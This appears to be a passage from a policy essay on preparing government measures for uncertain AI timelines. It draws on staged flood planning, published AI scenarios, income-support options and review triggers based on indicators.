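The asymmetry argument holds for measures that are cheap, useful in most futures and easy to reverse. Sarma and colleagues' examples include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international coordination. These would be useful in 2030 or 2050, and would remain useful if researchers replaced today's methods with quite different ones.

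The critics are right about measures that are expensive, hard to undo or good only if AI arrives on a particular schedule. Examples include broad licensing and closing accountancy courses because AI may soon do the work, which would leave a shortage of accountants if it did not. Strict safety requirements that take effect soon also make sense mainly if timelines are short, so a government that adopts them should say openly that it is assuming this.

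Security is a harder case. Sarma and colleagues argue that policies against dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building testing facilities too early. That is a good reason to build the facilities and give their staff access to models before release, but a weaker reason to restrict models that have passed the tests, because those restrictions have all the drawbacks the critics list.

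### Weighting futures by influence

Some people plan for early arrival more than its probability would justify, because they think their work would matter more if the milestone came soon. Few governments are ready, so an additional team might be the only one working on a problem. If the milestone arrives in 2036, many others will probably have worked on that problem by then. Planners also know who runs governments and AI companies today, and can design policies for them. Work aimed at early arrival often remains useful if the milestone comes later, whereas a ten-year programme may contribute nothing if it comes in two years.

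The official at 37 percent might think that a month's work does twice as much good if the milestone arrives by December 2031 as if it arrives later. Early arrival would then account for 54 percent of the work's expected value (2 × 37 out of 2 × 37 + 63), and it would be reasonable to give it about half of the attention. The official should still answer "37 percent" when a colleague asks how likely early arrival is. Giving 54 percent as a forecast would mislead the colleague, who may then double the weight on early arrival again.

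The threshold rule already includes influence if the official has estimated L correctly, because a measure that does more good in an early future averts a larger loss there. Raising both L and p for the same reason would count the influence twice.

Influence can also be greater if AI arrives late, because many of the best investments are slow. Training a generation of officials who understand AI, founding a research field or building trust between rival governments may achieve little in three years but a lot in 15. Someone who always chooses the fastest project never makes these investments, and will be poorly prepared if AI takes until 2040.

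Suppose a slow project starts to pay off after five years and is worthless if the milestone has arrived by then. If the probability of that is 51 percent, the project's expected value is 49 percent of what it would be without the milestone. It is the better choice if, without the milestone, it would do more than about twice as much good as the best quick project. The official who estimates 37 percent should require 1.6 times as much good, and the official who estimates 64 percent should require 2.8 times. Most slow projects would keep some of their value after the milestone, since a government will still need officials who understand AI, so these thresholds are probably too high.

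The longer AI takes to replace most office work, the less the world will resemble today's when it does. By 2036, different companies may lead the field, developers may build AI by a different method, and voters may care much more about it. A policy that names today's companies or depends on the current government's support is poor preparation for that world. General skills and institutions are better, because officials can use them in circumstances nobody foresaw.

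The right balance also depends on what others are doing. The first people to plan for early arrival can take on the most urgent work, which leaves less for those who join later. A government with no plans for the next three years should probably make those first. A foundation in a field where almost everyone is already preparing for 2028 may do more good by funding slower projects.

### The view that timelines do not matter

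Some campaigners for an indefinite pause in developing the most powerful AI think people spend far too much effort on timelines. They believe the danger is already too high, so the right policy is the same whether AI arrives in two years or ten. They argue that a plan that changes with every new model or forecast was too fragile to begin with. They also see people abandon promising projects that would have their greatest effect in 2029 for quicker ones that are worse even in the short run.

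Their general point follows from the threshold rule. No credible forecast puts the five-year probability below 0.1 percent, so none would change the decision about a measure with that threshold. Even when deciding about the testing team, an official can ignore most timeline news. The point about abandoned projects is also sound, because a median date of 2029 leaves an even chance that the project will be able to run past that year.

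But many government measures, including the rebuilt checks, have thresholds within the disputed range. Forecasts also help persuade people who do not yet think powerful AI is close. A new estimate may lead a finance minister to take the subject seriously for the first time, even if a campaigner who is already convinced learns nothing from it.

Whether timelines matter to the case for a pause depends on how much benefit the pause would give up. Suppose a pause gives up 2 units of benefit a year and averts a loss of 10. It is worthwhile if it begins one year before the dangerous system would have appeared, but not if it begins six years before, because 12 units will have been lost by then. The campaigners would reply that the possible loss includes human extinction and is incomparably larger. If that loss were 1,000 units and certain to happen without a pause, the pause would have to last 500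 years to give up as much. The campaigners are therefore confident that the date doesn't matter because of how large they think the loss is and how well they think a pause would prevent it, and better timeline estimates would not settle a disagreement about either.

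## Planning in stages when the date is unknown

A government can often spend a little on the first stage of a measure and decide about the rest once it knows more. The threshold rule leaves out this option because it treats each measure as a single purchase that the government makes now or not at all. Flood and water planners, who also have to prepare for changes whose timing they can't predict, use two methods for planning in stages.

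### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND book. In this method, planners start with several possible plans and use a computer to search for futures in which each would fail. Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then look for the plan that suits it best.

1. List the goals, the available actions and the uncertain facts, and build a model that connects them.
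2. Calculate how each plan performs in many futures, often thousands, each with a different combination of the uncertain facts.
3. Find out what the futures in which a plan fails have in common.
4. Change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again.
5. Ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be to justify a different plan.

For example, a government might be considering a new benefit system for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. Building it takes four years from January 2027 and costs 6 units. Each year that people need the system before it is ready costs another 2 units, and each year it stands unused costs half a unit in upkeep. If the government waits, it starts building a year after large job losses begin, when they show up in the statistics.

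Under a staged plan, the government first spends two years and 2 units on the design, the legislation and the payment records. It builds the rest only after a trigger that comes a year before the job losses. This second stage takes two years and costs 5 units.

| Large job losses begin | Cost of building now | Cost of waiting | Cost of the staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
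| January 2033 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| January 2039 | 10 | 16 | 9 |
| Not before 2045 | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest regret | 13 | 9 | 2 |

The staged plan is the cheapest in only one of the four futures, but it is never more than 2 units worse than the best alternative. Its weakness is the trigger. If the government misses the trigger and notices the job losses only in the statistics, the system will be three years late. For losses that begin in 2033, this delay would bring the staged plan's cost to 13 units, 6 more than building now. The obvious improvement is a second trigger or a fixed review date.

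Probabilities are used only in the last step. Waiting costs less on average than the staged plan only if the chance of no large job losses before 2045 exceeds a threshold of between 71 and 78 percent, depending on when the losses would otherwise begin. The most sceptical of the three officials gives AI a 56 percent chance of being able to do most office work by 2036, so that official should wait only if adoption is likely to be very slow.

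The result depends on the invented costs and on which futures the analysts include. Adding ten more futures without job losses would make waiting the best plan in most rows of the table, but it would not make those futures more likely.

### Adaptive policy pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) describes a method that Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed in the Netherlands for planning a sequence of actions. Every action works only up to some limit, which planners can know without knowing when it will be reached. For example, a sea wall might be high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could happen in 2050 or in 2090.

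Planners first work out the limit of the present policy, then list the actions that could replace it, with the limit of each. They draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with a change of line wherever an action reaches its limit. They then choose a first action that keeps good routes open, and decide what to monitor and when to start preparing the next action.

The signal to start preparing has to come before the limit. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 convincing false applications a month, written by AI, and has enough staff to catch up to 1,600. Beyond that it needs automated checks, which take 18 months to install. The office should start installing them when the monthly number reaches

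limit / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

The starting point is 1,600/2³, or 200 false applications a month, if they double every six months, and 800 if they double every 18 months. An office that doesn't know the growth rate could start at 200 to be safe, but if applications doubled only every 18 months, the new checks would be ready three years before the office needed them, and it would have to maintain them in the meantime.

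### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood defences are the best-known real case of planning in stages. The Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river, has protected the city from storm surges since 1982. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan assumes the sea will rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100 but can be adapted to a rise of 2.7 metres.

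The agency considered four kinds of option for later in the century. It could improve the existing walls and barrier, store floodwater on low-lying land, build a new barrier further downstream, or build one with locks so that ships could pass while the gates were closed. It did not have to choose in 2012, so it planned to maintain and improve the present defences first, choose among the larger options around 2050, and have the chosen one working by 2070. In the meantime, local planners were to keep riverside land free, because new housing there could make it impossible to raise a wall later.

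The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the height of storm surges, river flow, the condition of the defences, how often the barrier closes, and how much people have built on the flood plain. It reviews the plan every five years and does a fuller review every ten.

In the winter of 2013–14 the barrier closed 50 times, a record, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. The agency still kept the main timetable at its five-year review. One wet winter is weak evidence of a lasting change, and an automatic rule based on closures alone might have led the agency to overreact.

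The ten-year review changed more. In the updated plan of 2023, the agency brought forward the choice of a long-term option from 2050 to 2040, and the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The agency could move these dates without starting again because the plan already contained the options.

AI is harder to plan for in this way. Tide gauges measure sea level precisely, and the sea rises by millimetres a year. If the METR time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold between yearly reviews, and the test may change in that time. A government that borrowed the agency's method would need much more frequent reviews and several indicators that could replace one another.

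### What a year's delay costs

A benefit system that takes four years to build would be ready in December 2030 if the government started now. With weights of 30/40/30, the pooled probability of reaching the capability milestone is 28.4 percent by December 2028 and 51.1 percent by December 2031. If it rises in a straight line between those dates, by about 7.6 points a year, it reaches 44 percent by December 2030. Starting a year later would therefore raise the chance that the milestone arrives before the system is ready from 44 percent to 51 percent.

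| Weights (research feedback/present trends/slow progress) | Chance of being overtaken if work starts now | If work starts a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10/40/50 | 30% | 37% |
| 30/40/30 | 44% | 51% |
| 50/35/15 | 56% | 64% |

The three officials disagree by 26 points about whether the system would be ready in time, but they all think a year's delay adds 7 or 8 points to the risk, so they could agree on the cost of the delay. If being overtaken would mean a loss of 10 units, the delay raises the middle official's expected loss by 0.76 units. Preparatory work in 2027 would be worth spending up to that amount on if it kept the 2030 date achievable.

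Most people will need the system only when employers use AI to replace them. If deployment takes at least three years, a system that is ready in December 2030 will be too late for the deployment milestone only if the capability milestone arrives before December 2027. The chance of that is about 14 percent, assuming the cumulative probability rises in a straight line from zero today. For a system that is ready in December 2031, the chance is 28 percent, so a year's delay doubles the risk. If there is a one-in-four chance that deployment takes only one year, these figures become 20 and 32 percent. The risk of being late could be higher, because large job losses could begin well before AI is doing most office work.

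### Which evidence should move which policy

A government does not need to tie all its policies to the same date. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by the kind of evidence that should prompt action. Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers directed, fact-checked and revised it. Readers can judge the sorting for themselves because it rests on argument rather than measurements.

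Security measures should depend on what AI models have been shown to do. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if the company never sells it. Officials therefore need to test models before release and ask whether a new ability would help an attacker in practice, since the attacker may still lack equipment or practical skill.

Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Research programmes and training take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them whenever a forecast changes would waste much of the money. However, a programme that produces nothing for eight years is worth less to someone who expects the milestone in two, so the argument is strongest for work that also produces something useful along the way.

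A government can wait for effects such as job losses and falling wages before deciding which workers to support and by how much. But better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that people keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administrative work to set up. The government should therefore build the system for funding and delivering support in advance, and let the job figures determine how much it pays out.

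The table gives one policy for each horizon.

| Horizon | Policy | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | A government team tests new models before release for their ability to commit fraud and break into public computer systems | What the models can do in the tests |
| Five years | The labour ministry builds a payment system that can quickly support large numbers of displaced office workers | Job and wage figures, which determine the payments but not the start of construction |
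| Ten years | The research ministry funds independent AI measurement, including doctoral places and public computing power | The quality and usefulness of the research, not the latest forecast |

Only the payment system requires the government to commit a lot of money before it knows whether it will need the system, so building in stages makes the most sense there.

### How governments use scenarios

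Officials can test such plans against ready-made scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British departments five. The office, which advises ministers on science, wrote an earlier set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They picked five factors that were both important and uncertain and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that made no sense, and the experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most varied and informative.

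The 2026 version uses six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job displacement and international cooperation. Job displacement is now separate from adoption, because firms could use AI widely without replacing many people. The office rewrote all the scenarios with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Effect on jobs |
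|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Automates many digital tasks but needs occasional human help | Losses mainly in junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | Much the same, but freely downloadable models are nearly as good as the best commercial ones | Considerable losses |
| Augmented Growth | Can automate most tasks of a remote worker | Some losses, but many new jobs, and people stay involved in most tasks |
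| Transformation Economy | Can automate most tasks of a remote worker from 2029 | Employers replace a large share of cognitive workers |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | Widespread losses |

Even in Slow Burn, AI is considerably more capable than it was in mid-2026 and writes nearly all code. AI approaches or passes the capability milestone in three of the five scenarios, but this does not imply a 60 percent chance, because the office chose the scenarios to differ from one another and deliberately gave them no probabilities. It also left out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and compare the results.

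The benefit system is a good example of a plan to test. In Slow Burn, it would be ready before many people needed it. In Transformation Economy, many office workers would lose their jobs before it was finished in December 2030, so the government would also need to make temporary payments through its existing systems. Most of the profits from AI would go abroad in that scenario, so a plan to pay for the benefits by taxing British AI companies would fail.

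The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, and the Government Office for Science warns that this may be wrong. A department should therefore add a scenario in which AI can do most office work but law, habit or mistrust keeps people in their jobs.

The office says departments have used the scenarios widely to stress-test policies and regularly ask for them. That is evidence of demand, but it does not show that any department changed a decision because of them. The Thames reviews are stronger evidence for planning in stages because they record the old date, the new date and the reason for the change. Departments could keep a similar record of which scenario a policy failed in and what they changed.

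Publication can also be slow. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the original set, came out in April 2025, about two years after the work began, and AI had improved a great deal by then.

Other governments and research groups have done similar work. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses a method close to the British one to build five scenarios for policymakers, including some in which progress levels off.

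Unlike written scenarios, games require players to decide what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could handle. The games show what experienced people would find missing in a crisis, but they provide little evidence of how likely that crisis is, because the designers chose it in advance.

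### Economic policies that work in more than one future

Support for people who lose their jobs to AI has to work whether they are few or a large part of the workforce. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models both possibilities for the United States. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

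*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, evaluates eleven policies with this range in mind. It assesses whether a policy would hold up across scenarios separately from whether it is feasible, and also considers welfare, resilience, and people's agency and democratic power. Separating the tests is sensible, because a policy could work in every future and still be impossible to pass or administer. The DeepMind Institute published the essay, and *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's essays do not represent Google's official view.

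The Google DeepMind paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human work. It recommends phasing in support, with a negative income tax at the centre and targeted industrial policy alongside it. The comparison comes from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, so it is weaker evidence than results from policies governments have tried.

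Under a negative income tax, the tax office pays people whose income is below a set level. Suppose the government pays half the difference between a person's income and $30,000. A clerk who earns $60,000 gets nothing. If AI replaces the clerk, the payment is $15,000 a year, and if the clerk then finds a job that pays $20,000, it falls to $5,000. Paying a million people with no income would cost $15 billion a year, and paying ten million would cost $150 billion. Spending would rise as more people needed help, without anyone having to declare a crisis.

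Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would instead change the type of support as the problem gets worse. In its "10% scenario", the priority is expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for particular sectors and for basic needs. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments would need lasting income replacement, perhaps through a basic income, a public investment fund or shares in companies. Anthropic is less certain about these measures because no country has faced such a situation.

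The table compares four kinds of support in the mildest and most extreme of the three scenarios Korinek and colleagues modelled. The entries are rough judgements rather than ratings from any of these studies.

| Policy | Modest change | Extreme change | Main dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Works well | Payments end before many people find work | New jobs |
| Retraining | Useful for some workers | Little use if AI also learns the new job | Knowing which jobs will last |
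| Negative income tax | Adds little cost after the initial set-up | Keeps paying, at very high cost | Enough tax revenue |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | Small returns | Potentially large returns | Buying the shares early |

A negative income tax holds up best as a way of delivering money, but it still needs funding. In the extreme scenario, the share of American income that goes to workers falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages would return to their original level once the economy had grown by a third (0.45 × 4/3 = 0.60), which would take about two years at the scenario's growth rate of 15 percent a year. The United States could therefore keep much of its tax base, but a country whose AI profits went abroad might not. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied how several AI scenarios would affect American federal debt and concluded that policies that work in different scenarios would be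 especially valuable.

AI companies have an interest in this debate because they might have to pay for some of the measures. Governments should get independent estimates before they decide who pays.

### Whether to name triggers in advance

A trigger can save time when time matters most, because officials who have already agreed what evidence would justify the next stage can act on it without reopening the argument about timelines. In the benefit-system example, missing the trigger delayed the system by two years.

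In their summary, Sarma and colleagues call for explicit triggers, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But in a later chapter they warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, mastered tests that were meant to last for years and gained users very quickly, yet none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify, people dispute what they mean, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

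Both suggested triggers illustrate the difficulty. One does not specify how reliably AI must complete a project of several weeks. If such a project means 80 hours of work, and METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months from its May 2026 level, AI would reach the threshold around February 2027 at 50 percent reliability and around December 2027 at 80 percent. For the other trigger, officials would have to decide what counts as automated. Google DeepMind could be above or below that trigger's 50 percent line, depending on the definition, because AI writes most of its code but people still contribute to most changes.

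The November disagreement over whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration was similar. An organisation that has to act when it crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed it yet.

These are good arguments against automatic responses, but weaker ones against triggers that only require a review. A mistaken review wastes a few weeks of officials' time, while launching a national benefit system by mistake could cost billions. The government can therefore set a low threshold for holding a review and ask for more evidence before it spends heavily. Past thresholds may have had so little effect partly because no particular official had to respond to them.

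### Four indicators and their review dates

The government could start with four indicators and hold the first review in June 2027. The thresholds below are illustrations, and reaching any of them would prompt a review.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Threshold | Who should measure it | Review dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of complete office projects on which human judges accept AI's work | 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which contains few office projects | 50% | A public testing body, such as the AI Security Institute | June and December |
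| Share of past government cases that AI handles correctly at no more than an official's cost | No baseline yet | 95% in any large department | The national audit office | June and December |
| Pace of AI progress inside leading companies | About double the earlier pace at Anthropic, no significant speed-up reported by Google DeepMind in October | A second company doubles its pace | Outside assessors with access to company data | June and December |
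| Employment and pay in occupations exposed to AI, compared with other occupations | A 19% employment gap for Americans aged 22 to 25, no comparable gap for experienced workers | A 5% gap among workers over 30 | The national statistics office, from payroll tax records | March, June, September and December |

The test on government cases would track the capability milestone most closely, because it measures both quality and cost on real office work. The auditors should keep the cases secret so that companies can't train their models on them. They should add new cases every year but also reuse some old ones, so they can tell whether a change in the score came from the AI or from the difficulty of the cases.

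Pay belongs in the table because AI may affect wages before employment. The economist Alex Imas, who co-wrote the DeepMind essay, expects this order. He also recommends tracking how well AI agents work together, which most benchmarks don't measure. The public testing body could measure this by including projects that need several agents in its tests.

Using several indicators reduces the damage from a single bad measurement. Suppose each of the four indicators has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm at any review, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 34 percent, but the chance of two or more is only 5 percent. If a real change would make each indicator cross its threshold 70 percent of the time, at least two would cross theirs 92 percent of the time. The government could therefore review its plans when one indicator crosses its threshold and start the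 next stage of a prepared plan when two do, unless the review finds a good reason not to.

If the government waited for job losses, it would lose much of the warning. Until job losses appear, only the other three indicators can give a signal, and the chance that at least two of them do falls to 78 percent. Errors are also likely to be correlated, because a model that companies have tuned to tests could do misleadingly well on more than one. The fixed review dates guard against both problems, since officials have to look at the evidence even if no indicator has crossed its threshold.

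The government should also name an official responsible for calling each review and require a written decision within 30 days. A minister who decides not to start the next stage should have to publish the reason and the date of the next review.
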